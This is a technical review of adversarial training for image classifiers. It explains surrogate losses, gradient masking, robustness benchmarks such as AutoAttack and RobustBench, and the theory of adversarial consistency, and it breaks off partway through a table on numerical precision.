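# Gradient masking and non-convergence in adversarial training with surrogate losses

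## Adversarial training, its losses and gradient masking

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and teaches it the right answer for each altered input. Whether the model answers wrongly gives an attack no direction in which to change the input, so in practice the attack increases a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Training can end in a model on which the attack fails although harmful alterations still exist, a condition researchers call gradient masking. Anyone who tests that model with the same kind of attack will think it much more robust than it is.

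Most of the research concerns image classifiers, for which the definitions are also simplest. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ takes an image $x$ and computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each of $K$ classes $i$. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Suppose the model correctly classifies $x$ as class $y$. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the model assigns to a class other than $y$. The distance $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. For images, it is usually measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets the attacker change every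 colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the model misclassifies an input and 0 if it does not. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog. An attacker alters a few pixels, and the logits change to 4.9, 3.1 and 0. The image is now closer to being misclassified, but the 0-1 loss is still 0. As the perturbation varies, the loss stays constant except where it jumps between 0 and 1. Its gradient is zero where the loss is constant and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker can't use it to choose a perturbation. The developer has the same problem when adjusting the model's parameters.

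### The min-max problem and one training step

What the developer would like to solve, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write it, is a minimisation over parameters of the worst 0-1 loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. What developers solve in practice is the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with a differentiable loss $L$ in its place:

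$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the inner maximisation, in which the attacker searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ while the model stays fixed. The outer minimisation is over $\theta$. The formula is appealing because it guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the model if the worst-case loss is close to zero. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and an actual attack returns the loss at whatever point it reached. That loss may be well below the maximum.

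One training step runs like this. The program draws a batch of images with their labels. For each image it picks a random starting point $x^0$ inside the budget and then, with the parameters fixed, repeats the update of projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. Taking its sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The method is called projected gradient descent, even though it increases the loss, because it is descent on the negative loss. After the last update to the images, the program computes $L$ on the altered images and updates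 $\theta$ with one step of stochastic gradient descent before drawing the next batch.

For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. Seven steps of 2 could carry a pixel 14 away from its original value, so the projection has real work to do. Each update of the parameters also costs seven extra gradient computations, and that cost explains the lasting interest in a cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step of full size:

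$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM treats the loss as linear across the whole perturbation budget. When the loss is nearly linear, as it often is for small budgets, FGSM finds much the same adversarial examples as PGD.

Adversarial training updates the model on attacked images as if they were fixed data, even though the perturbations depend on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a continuously differentiable loss, because the gradient at an exact inner maximiser then yields a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Neither condition holds for real networks, since common components such as ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

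### Three surrogate losses

The default choice for $L$ is cross-entropy. It first turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

The margin loss works on the logits directly. It is the highest logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one:

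$$\mathrm{margin} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Many papers call the margin loss the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Its natural threshold is zero, since a positive value means that some wrong class scores higher than the right one. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and a perturbation can raise it considerably without changing the predicted class.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $p$ for the model's probabilities on the clean image and $q$ for those on the perturbed image, it is

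$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

An attack that maximises this quantity needs no label, because it searches for the perturbation that changes the model's output most. The training method TRADES uses such an attack.

Here are all of these on the cat photograph from above, with natural logarithms:

| Quantity | Original image (5, 3, 0) | Altered image (4.9, 3.1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
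| 0-1 loss | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.133 | 0.159 |
| Margin loss | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.002 |

The small change alters all three surrogate losses but not the 0-1 loss. An attack can use the gradient of any of the three surrogates, though the perturbation it finds may depend on which one it uses.

### Gradient masking

The term comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They used it for defences that leave a model without "useful gradients", and their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar stored example. Such a model offers an attacker nothing to differentiate. It may still have adversarial examples, and the attacker can find them by a detour: query the model for labels, train an ordinary network to imitate it, attack the imitation,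 and try the results on the original. (The imitation is a substitute model and has nothing to do with a surrogate loss.)

The same paper reports an early measurement of masking in adversarial training. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM on the network's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples from the substitute, made without access to the network's parameters, succeeded 38.54% of the time. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the large gap disappeared, and the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that robustness to very small perturbations is a form of gradient masking.

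This section uses "gradient masking" to mean a condition in which a model's gradients do not lead attacks to adversarial examples that exist. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a critique of a robustness score called CLEVER, says that gradients can be useless because they are too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, and that a defender can produce such gradients unintentionally. Masking also comes in degrees, which is the starting point of *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022).

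Masking differs from robustness in that adversarial examples still exist within the box of allowed perturbations. The margin loss is positive where the model misclassifies, so for a robust model it stays below zero throughout the box, though it may have local maxima. For a masked model it is positive somewhere in the box, but near the clean image it is flat or rises to a small local maximum in another direction, where an attack that follows the gradient stops. In both cases the attack finds no adversarial example. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, plotted the cross-entropy loss around test images for a network trained on one-step attacks and found the masked pattern. The loss curved sharply near the image, and its gradient there indicated little about the loss further away. They also pointed out that both kinds of model can be solutions of the training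 problem, because they get the same low loss if training scores them only on the points its attack reaches.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Most of the seven masked gradients by design, for instance through a step with no derivative or random changes to the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called these cases "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish them from models that learn during training to break gradient descent. A model adversarially trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks, which did not contradict its developers' claims. Adversarial training therefore does not always produce learned masking, and much depends on which attack and which loss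 the developer trains with.

### What "convergence" can mean

An attack converges when further steps no longer raise the surrogate loss for a fixed model. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and the final values were close together, which they took as evidence that PGD finds about as high a loss as any gradient method will. Croce and Hein later ran PGD with a range of fixed step sizes on Mądry and colleagues' models and others. The loss tended to level off below the value that their adaptive version of PGD reached, so a plateau is weaker evidence of a maximum than it seems.

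A training loop converges when the loss on the attacked images stops falling and the parameters settle. People also write that training "converged to a robust model", meaning that for most inputs, no adversarial example exists within the budget. This property of the finished model holds or fails regardless of what any attack finds.

None of these guarantees the others. PGD also levels off quickly on undefended networks, which have almost no robustness. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget fitted those examples but showed no robustness to PGD, so training had succeeded only against a weak attack. They also trained very small networks against PGD, and these settled on predicting one fixed class for every image. Such a network is useless as a classifier, even though no perturbation can change its prediction.

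A model can be robust even when attacks on it fail to converge. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit model that had been trained so that its robustness could be proved mathematically. The proof shows that its accuracy is at least 93.32% under any attack within the budget, even if every attack run on the model gets stuck at the first step. Training doesn't have to converge either, since a copy of a model saved halfway through, while the loss is still falling, can already be fairly robust.

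### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Proofs of that kind are rare for models with competitive accuracy, so researchers mostly rely on robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This measured figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can lower it. The robustness overestimation is the difference between the robust accuracy measured under the weaker attack and that measured under the stronger one.

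Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune, to make figures from different papers comparable. Two are versions of their Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress slows and restarts from the best point so far. The first maximises cross-entropy. The second targets nine wrong classes in turn and maximises a margin loss divided by a difference between logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that improve its objective, and stops after 5,000 queries. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

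AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The mixture of attacks matters, since one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack alone but fell to zero under the attack with the rescaled margin.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models with AutoAttack. It restricts entries with random components or an internal optimisation loop, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It also accepts outside evaluations that use attacks built for a particular model, and these can change which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers the 98 robust models listed for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench reports the same AutoAttack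 figure but lists 73.10% as the model's best known robust accuracy and ranks it second.

MeanSparse is an operator that its developers add to a network after adversarial training. They added it to the network now in first place, which scores 73.71% without it. The lower figure for MeanSparse comes from Auto-PGD combined with a technique from Athalye and colleagues, which runs the model unchanged but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of the operator. With that gradient, an apparent gain of 1.57 points over the plain network became a loss of 0.61. An older network also scored 71.07% without the operator, and with it scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the adapted attack. Gradient masking is the most likely explanation in both cases.

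The best robust accuracy on the list is 73.71%, from a very large network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images. That network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and a network with ordinary training has a robust accuracy of zero.

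## What a surrogate loss guarantees to the defender and to the attacker

In ordinary machine learning, developers have minimised surrogate losses for decades. The usual surrogates are upper bounds on the 0-1 loss, in some cases after multiplication by a constant, so an average surrogate loss of 0.05, after any such scaling, means an error rate of at most 5%. In adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same surrogate, and Robey and colleagues pointed out that the upper-bound argument does not cover this use. The 0-1 loss can stay at zero while its upper bound rises, so an attack can raise the surrogate as far as the perturbation budget allows without causing a mistake.

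A lower bound on the 0-1 loss would serve the attacker better, because the model must have made a mistake whenever the bound is above zero. Robey and colleagues therefore want the defender to minimise an upper bound and the attacker to maximise a lower bound. The two sides then optimise different quantities, which is why their paper's title calls for a "non-zero-sum game".

The upper limit on the cross-entropy loss of a correct prediction depends on the number of classes, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. If the model misclassifies an input, some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the prediction is correct, the right class only has to be more probable than each of the others. With $K$ classes, its probability can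 be barely above $1/K$ and the loss almost $\ln K$, which is 2.303 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. On that dataset, a loss between 0.693 and 2.303 can come from either a correct or an incorrect prediction.

Robey and colleagues use this range to show how an attack goes wrong. Suppose one perturbation spreads the probability almost evenly over ten classes, with the correct class slightly ahead, and another puts 51% on a wrong class and 49% on the correct one. Only the second causes a misclassification, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.713, while the first has a loss near 2.3. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first and miss the error.

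### A three-class example

That comparison leaves open whether a single model can offer the attacker both options. Robey and colleagues also give a complete model for which the exact maximum of cross-entropy misses an error. It is linear, takes two numbers as input and has three classes, with logits

$$z(x_1,x_2) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1).$$

The input is $(0,-1)$, the correct class is class 1, and the attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm) of at most 0.8. After a perturbation $\delta$ the logits are $(1-\delta_2, -\delta_1, \delta_1)$, so the cross-entropy is

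$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\big(1 + (e^{\delta_1}+e^{-\delta_1})\,e^{\delta_2-1}\big).$$

Increasing $\delta_2$ lowers the logit of the correct class. Changing $\delta_1$ raises the logit of one wrong class and lowers that of the other by the same amount. For any choice of $\delta_1$, a larger $\delta_2$ always raises the loss, so the attacker uses up the budget by setting $\delta_2 = \sqrt{0.64-\delta_1^2}$. The attacker still has to choose the $\delta_1$ that maximises

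$$\log(e^{\delta_1}+e^{-\delta_1}) + \sqrt{0.64-\delta_1^2}.$$

The derivative is $\tanh\delta_1 - \delta_1/\sqrt{0.64-\delta_1^2}$. For positive $\delta_1$, the first term is smaller than $\delta_1$ and the fraction is larger than $1.25\,\delta_1$, so the derivative is negative. The function is symmetric, so its maximum is at $\delta_1 = 0$ and the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy is $(0, 0.8)$.

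| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.551 | −1.000 | 1 (correct) |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | −0.200 | 1 (correct) |
| (0.566, 0.566) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.920 | 0.131 | 3 (wrong) |

The budget contains an adversarial example, but the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy isn't one. The search found that maximum, and the loss has no other local maximum in the budget, so further steps or restarts only lead back to $(0, 0.8)$. Only an attack that also checked the points it passed through might find the error.

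The cause is the sum inside the logarithm, which has one term for every wrong class. At $(0, 0.8)$ both wrong logits are 0.2 below the correct one, and their terms add up to $2e^{-0.2} = 1.637$. At $(0.566, 0.566)$ the logit for class 3 is 0.131 above the correct one, but the logit for class 2 is 1 below it, and the sum is $e^{0.131} + e^{-1} = 1.508$. The loss is therefore higher at the first point, even though only the second is misclassified.

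With two classes, the sum has a single term and cross-entropy becomes $\log(1+e^{\text{margin}})$. This rises whenever the margin loss rises, so the two losses reach their maxima at the same perturbation. The same is true of any surrogate that strictly decreases as the correct logit increases relative to the wrong one. An exact attack on cross-entropy with two classes therefore finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, and the failure in the table can occur only with three or more classes.

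### Attacking the margin, one class at a time

Robey and colleagues' remedy for the attacker is the margin loss. Their Proposition 1 concerns the problem

$$\max_{j\neq y}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta).$$

If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. Otherwise, none exists within the budget. This follows from the definition of an adversarial example as a point where some wrong logit exceeds the correct one, and it holds for any classifier, linear or not. In the example above, the difference for class 3 is $\delta_1+\delta_2-1$, which is largest at $(0.566, 0.566)$. The difference for class 2 is largest at $(-0.566, 0.566)$. Both perturbations are adversarial examples.

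Robey and colleagues used this result to build an attack called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), which runs one gradient search per wrong class. Each search raises the margin, meaning that class's logit minus the correct class's logit, and BETA returns the perturbation with the highest margin. Gowal and colleagues had published a multi-targeted attack in 2019. Robey and colleagues credit them with finding that such attacks estimate robustness more accurately, though the theorem in the 2019 paper covered only linear functions. AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD also attacks one class at a time.

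Nine CIFAR-10 models from the top of RobustBench kept only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points more accuracy under BETA with thirty steps than under AutoAttack with a hundred steps and five restarts. BETA was also about five times faster on average. But targeted Auto-PGD, which Robey and colleagues also limited to thirty steps, equalled or slightly beat BETA on all nine models. The results are therefore better evidence for attacking the margin class by class than for BETA in particular. They also don't show how BETA would perform on a model with masked gradients, because the gradient attacks all measured nearly the same accuracy on these nine.

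Proposition 1 also requires the true maximum, but for a deep network BETA finds only a local one. In one of Robey and colleagues' tests, the final checkpoint of a PGD-trained network kept 40.21% accuracy against ten steps of BETA and 39.45% against forty steps of ordinary PGD. BETA was slightly weaker in this test because using the right objective did not make up for its incomplete search.

The experiments of Le and colleagues give some idea of what the choice of loss costs in practice. They attacked one medium-sized network (a ResNet-18) for each of three image collections, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Two of their attacks use the same optimiser, Auto-PGD, and differ only in the loss. The minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues (2022) also works on the margin. The figures are the accuracy left, in percent:

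| Data set | Classes | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, rescaled margin | Minimum-margin attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.39 | 57.61 | 56.01 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 33.55 | 28.85 | 27.90 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 29.36 | 27.34 | 25.66 | 25.26 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the rescaled margin lowered the accuracy by 0.8, 4.7 and 2.0 points. The drop is smallest with ten classes, where the range between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$ is also narrowest. That fits the explanation above, but three networks are too few to establish a trend. Part of the drop may also occur because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks when a model is very confident.

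### What a small worst-case loss proves

Robey and colleagues go further and write that the use of a surrogate in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This is too strong. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, so at each point the 0-1 loss is at most the cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$. An inequality that holds at every point of the budget also holds between the two maxima:

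$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \text{0-1 loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}.$$

If the maximum cross-entropy over the allowed perturbations of an input is below 0.693, that input has no adversarial example. If this maximum averages 0.07 over a data set, at most about 10% of the inputs have one. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy may not be the one the attacker wanted, but this doesn't harm the defender when the highest loss is still too low for an error. The argument holds for any number of classes, but it requires the exact maximum, and that maximum must be small.

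In the three-class example it is possible to work out what happens at every budget:

| Budget | Highest cross-entropy | Does an adversarial example exist? | What exact maximisation of cross-entropy achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.307 | below 0.693 | no | proves that the input is robust |
| 0.307 to 0.707 | 0.693 to 0.913 | no | proves nothing |
| 0.707 to 1 | 0.913 to 1.099 | yes | misses it |
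| above 1 | above 1.099 | yes | finds one |

Above a budget of 1, the highest loss exceeds $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, which no correct prediction among three classes can reach. Robey and colleagues' budget of 0.8 is in the range where the attack misses the error. At that budget, the bound on the 0-1 loss is $0.970/0.693 = 1.40$, which is useless because the 0-1 loss never exceeds 1.

Real training falls short on both conditions. The loss an attack reaches can be well below the true maximum, so it doesn't limit the worst-case error. The true maximum is also not small in practice. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench fails on at least 26.29% of test images under attack, so its average worst-case cross-entropy must be at least 0.18. This minimum is higher for less robust networks, and once the average reaches 0.693, the bound no longer rules out an error on every image.

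When the loss is not small, a model with a lower worst-case loss is not necessarily more robust, even if the maximisation is exact. Le and colleagues proved this in a more general setting, where the attacker may spend more of the budget on some inputs than on others, and their theorems include the usual case of an equal limit for each input. For example, suppose two models classify 100 images into two classes, and neither model changes its output anywhere within the budget, so the attack makes no difference. Model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 on every image. It makes no errors, and its average cross-entropy is 0.691. Model B gives the correct class 0.499 on 99 images and almost 1 on the last. It gets 99 images wrong, but its average cross-entropy is 0.688, so a developer who compares the worst-case losses will choose it.

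Le and colleagues also found that a loss always ranks models by their robust error only if it has the same value for every correct prediction of a given class and rises by a fixed amount for an error. Such a loss is the 0-1 loss rescaled, with at most a constant added for each class. The margin loss does not meet this condition either. It solves the attacker's problem on a single image, but its average can still rank two models wrongly. They also identified pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and the error rate rank in opposite orders, using attacks to estimate the worst case.

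### Calibration and consistency

Statisticians usually require only that the error rate reach its lowest possible value when training drives the surrogate to its lowest possible value. This is a weaker requirement than ranking every pair of models correctly. Most of this theory concerns two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The classifier computes one score $f(x)$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive. The surrogate is a function $\phi$ of the product $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. Cross-entropy becomes $\phi(\alpha)=\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, also known as the logistic loss. It is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points.

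A loss is consistent if, for every distribution of data, any sequence of classifiers whose expected surrogate loss approaches the minimum also has an error rate that approaches the minimum. Calibration is the corresponding property at one input. For any fixed probability that the label there is $+1$, every score with nearly the lowest expected surrogate loss must also have nearly the lowest chance of error. Calibration is much easier to check because it involves a single number rather than a whole function. In ordinary classification with no restriction on the classifier, the two properties are equivalent. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) traces this result to work by Zhang, by Bartlett and colleagues, and by Steinwart. A convex loss has both properties exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as the logistic loss does.

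Adversarial consistency uses the same definition, but replaces both the surrogate and the 0-1 loss with their worst-case values over the perturbation budget. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) explain in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* why the older proofs do not carry over. The adversarial loss at $x$ depends on the classifier's scores at every input within the budget of $x$, so one cannot choose the best score at each input separately.

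### Why no convex loss is adversarially consistent

Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent in the adversarial setting. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a compact version of the counterexample. The two classes are equally likely and have the same uniform distribution over a small ball. The perturbation budget equals the ball's diameter, so the attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball. Because the inputs carry no information about the labels, the best possible error rate is 1/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this rate, since no perturbation changes its prediction.

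Suppose the $n$th classifier in a sequence gives a score of $+1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. If the label is $+1$, the attacker moves the input off the centre, where the classifier predicts $-1$. If the label is $-1$, the attacker moves it to the centre, where the classifier predicts $+1$. Every attack succeeds, so the error rate is 1 for every $n$.

This is not visible in the surrogate loss, whose worst-case value is $\phi(-1/n)$ for every input and label. For the logistic loss, that value is 0.744 at $n=10$, 0.698 at $n=100$ and 0.6936 at $n=1000$, and it approaches $\phi(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.6931$. No classifier can have a surrogate loss below $\phi(0)$ here, because for a convex loss the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. The surrogate loss of the sequence therefore converges to its minimum while the error rate stays at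 twice its minimum.

The limit of the sequence, a classifier with a score of zero everywhere, has the best possible error rate. Studying exact minimisers like this one is enough for ordinary losses but not in the adversarial setting, and iterative training only ever produces approximate minimisers. The jump at a single point is not essential, since a continuous function with a narrow spike at the centre gives the same worst-case losses.

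Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the average which appears in this argument decides the matter completely. For a continuous, non-increasing and non-negative loss that tends to zero for confident correct predictions, adversarial consistency holds exactly when

$$\inf_{\alpha}\; \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss for an input whose label is a coin toss, and the right side is the loss for a score of zero. If the inequality holds, committing to either label gives a lower expected loss than staying near zero. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\phi_\rho(\alpha) = \min(1, \max(1-\alpha/\rho,\,0))$, meets the condition. It is 1 for every score on the wrong side of zero, falls in a straight line to 0 at $\alpha=\rho$ and stays there. A score of zero has a loss of 1, while a score of $\rho$ has a loss of 0 or 1 depending on the label, which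 averages 1/2. Every score that minimises the expected loss is therefore at least $\rho$ away from zero. In the counterexample, the classifiers with scores of $\pm 1/n$ now have a surrogate loss of 1, while a constant classifier with a score of $\rho$ has a loss of 1/2. The misleading sequence therefore no longer approaches the minimum.

The $\rho$-margin loss has this guarantee, but it is flat for every misclassified input, so those inputs contribute nothing to a gradient update of the parameters. A sigmoid curve shifted to the right of zero also meets the criterion and has a nonzero slope everywhere, though it becomes nearly flat far from its centre.

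### The dispute over calibrated losses

These results followed several years of disagreement. In 2020 Bao, Scott and Sugiyama began the study of calibration for adversarial losses with linear classifiers. They proposed a set of calibrated surrogates and concluded that these were also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues accepted the calibration results, apart from subtle differences of definition, but rejected the inference that the calibrated surrogates were consistent. They extended the result that convex losses aren't calibrated to further families of classifiers, including small neural networks. They also proved that without assumptions about the data no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting, and found in simulations that many calibrated losses were not consistent. Robey and colleagues write that Awasthi and colleagues challenge the claim that convex losses aren't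 calibrated, but Awasthi and colleagues agree with Bao, Scott and Sugiyama on that claim.

The finding about continuous surrogates is compatible with the later proof for the $\rho$-margin loss, even though that loss is continuous, because the two papers consider different sets of classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues' analysis centres on restricted families such as linear models, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed allow every measurable function, which in practice means any function one could write down. Awasthi and colleagues also had a positive result for a $\rho$-margin-type loss, provided the family contains a classifier that attains the surrogate's minimum.

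Meunier and colleagues conjectured that a class of shifted losses is adversarially consistent, but they had no proof that any loss was. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture for the shifted sigmoid in 2023.

Frank and Niles-Weed's earlier paper, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022), should no longer count as evidence, because Frank withdrew it on 17 May 2023 over a mistake in its main theorem. The paper claimed to characterise the consistent losses for data with a continuous distribution and to give bounds on the error. The counterexample above uses a uniform distribution on a ball, which is continuous, so a continuous distribution is not enough to make convex losses consistent.

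### When convex losses do work

For continuous data, Frank (2024) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. In the counterexample, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$" are both optimal. They never agree, so every other classifier would have to be optimal too, but the one that predicts $+1$ only at the centre has an error rate of 1, and uniqueness fails. Uniqueness holds exactly when, under some optimal attack, the inputs for which both labels are equally likely have probability zero.

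Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, therefore calls the counterexample atypical. That is reasonable for photographs of cats and trucks, since an image is rarely equally likely to belong to either class. It is harder to know whether this still holds after an optimal attack, because the attack may move images of the two classes onto the same point, and nobody can compute such an attack for real images.

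The 2025 paper also bounds how quickly the error falls as the surrogate approaches its minimum. The bounds are simplest when some classifier makes no errors. The error rate is then at most the surrogate loss divided by $\phi(0)$, which is $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss. This matches the bound for cross-entropy above.

The guarantee weakens as labels get noisier. In ordinary classification, if the more likely label has a probability of at least $1/2+a$ at every input, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate loss multiplied by a constant that depends on $a$. For the logistic loss, the constant is 2.7 when that minimum probability is 90% and about 50 when it is 60%. Frank extends bounds of this form to adversarial training, where the condition applies to the labels after an optimal attack. A linear bound holds without any such condition for losses that meet the criterion of Frank and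 Niles-Weed. Whether these bounds are the best possible is still open.

### What the theory assumes

These consistency results all assume that the surrogate loss is evaluated at the exact worst case within the budget, so they do not cover training against an approximate attack. Mianjy and Arora did prove convergence guarantees for training against a gradient attack, PGD with a "reflected" cross-entropy as the attacker's objective, but only for two classes and two-layer networks.

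The restriction to two classes also leaves out part of the attacker's problem. With two classes, exact maximisation of cross-entropy finds an adversarial example if there is one. The failure in the three-class example therefore cannot occur in the setting Frank and Niles-Weed study, but it can occur in image classifiers with ten or a thousand classes.

The results for unrestricted classifiers also assume that training can choose any function. A network of fixed size can represent only a much smaller set of functions, and the one with the lowest surrogate loss may be a poor classifier, even without an attacker. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result of Ben-David and colleagues on linear classifiers. In that result, the minimiser of a convex surrogate has an error rate arbitrarily close to 1, although another linear classifier makes almost no errors.

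## How the attacker's gradient vanishes or misleads

Even when a loss is maximized at an adversarial example, PGD can find that maximum only if the gradient is nonzero and leads toward it. A short derivation shows how each condition can fail for cross-entropy.

Write $m_j = z_j - z_y$ for the margin of a wrong class $j$ over the correct class $y$. Differentiating cross-entropy with respect to the image gives

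$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $\nabla_x z_y$ is the same as $\sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_y$. After this substitution the term for $j=y$ cancels, which leaves

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\, \nabla_x m_j.$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient the direction that raises its margin fastest, weighted by its probability. In the cat photograph with logits 5, 3 and 0, dog has a weight of 0.119 and frog 0.006. The weights add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. The directions for different classes can also cancel, as the sideways parts did in the three-class example.

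### Confidence and rounding

With two classes there is only one weight, $1/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one. The weight is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and about $2\times10^{-9}$ at a gap of 20. In exact arithmetic this shrinkage would not affect PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient.

However, neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where adjacent numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart and the smallest positive number is $1.4\times10^{-45}$. Software computes the gradient of cross-entropy at the logits by subtracting 1 from the correct class's entry in the list of probabilities. Once the logit gap reaches about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and its gradient entry becomes exactly zero. The wrong class's entry remains, so the attack still pushes the wrong logit up but no longer pushes the correct one down.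 Near a gap of 103, the wrong class's probability rounds to zero, and no gradient is left.

| Logit gap | Exact weight | Correct class's entry (32-bit) | Wrong class's entry (32-bit) |
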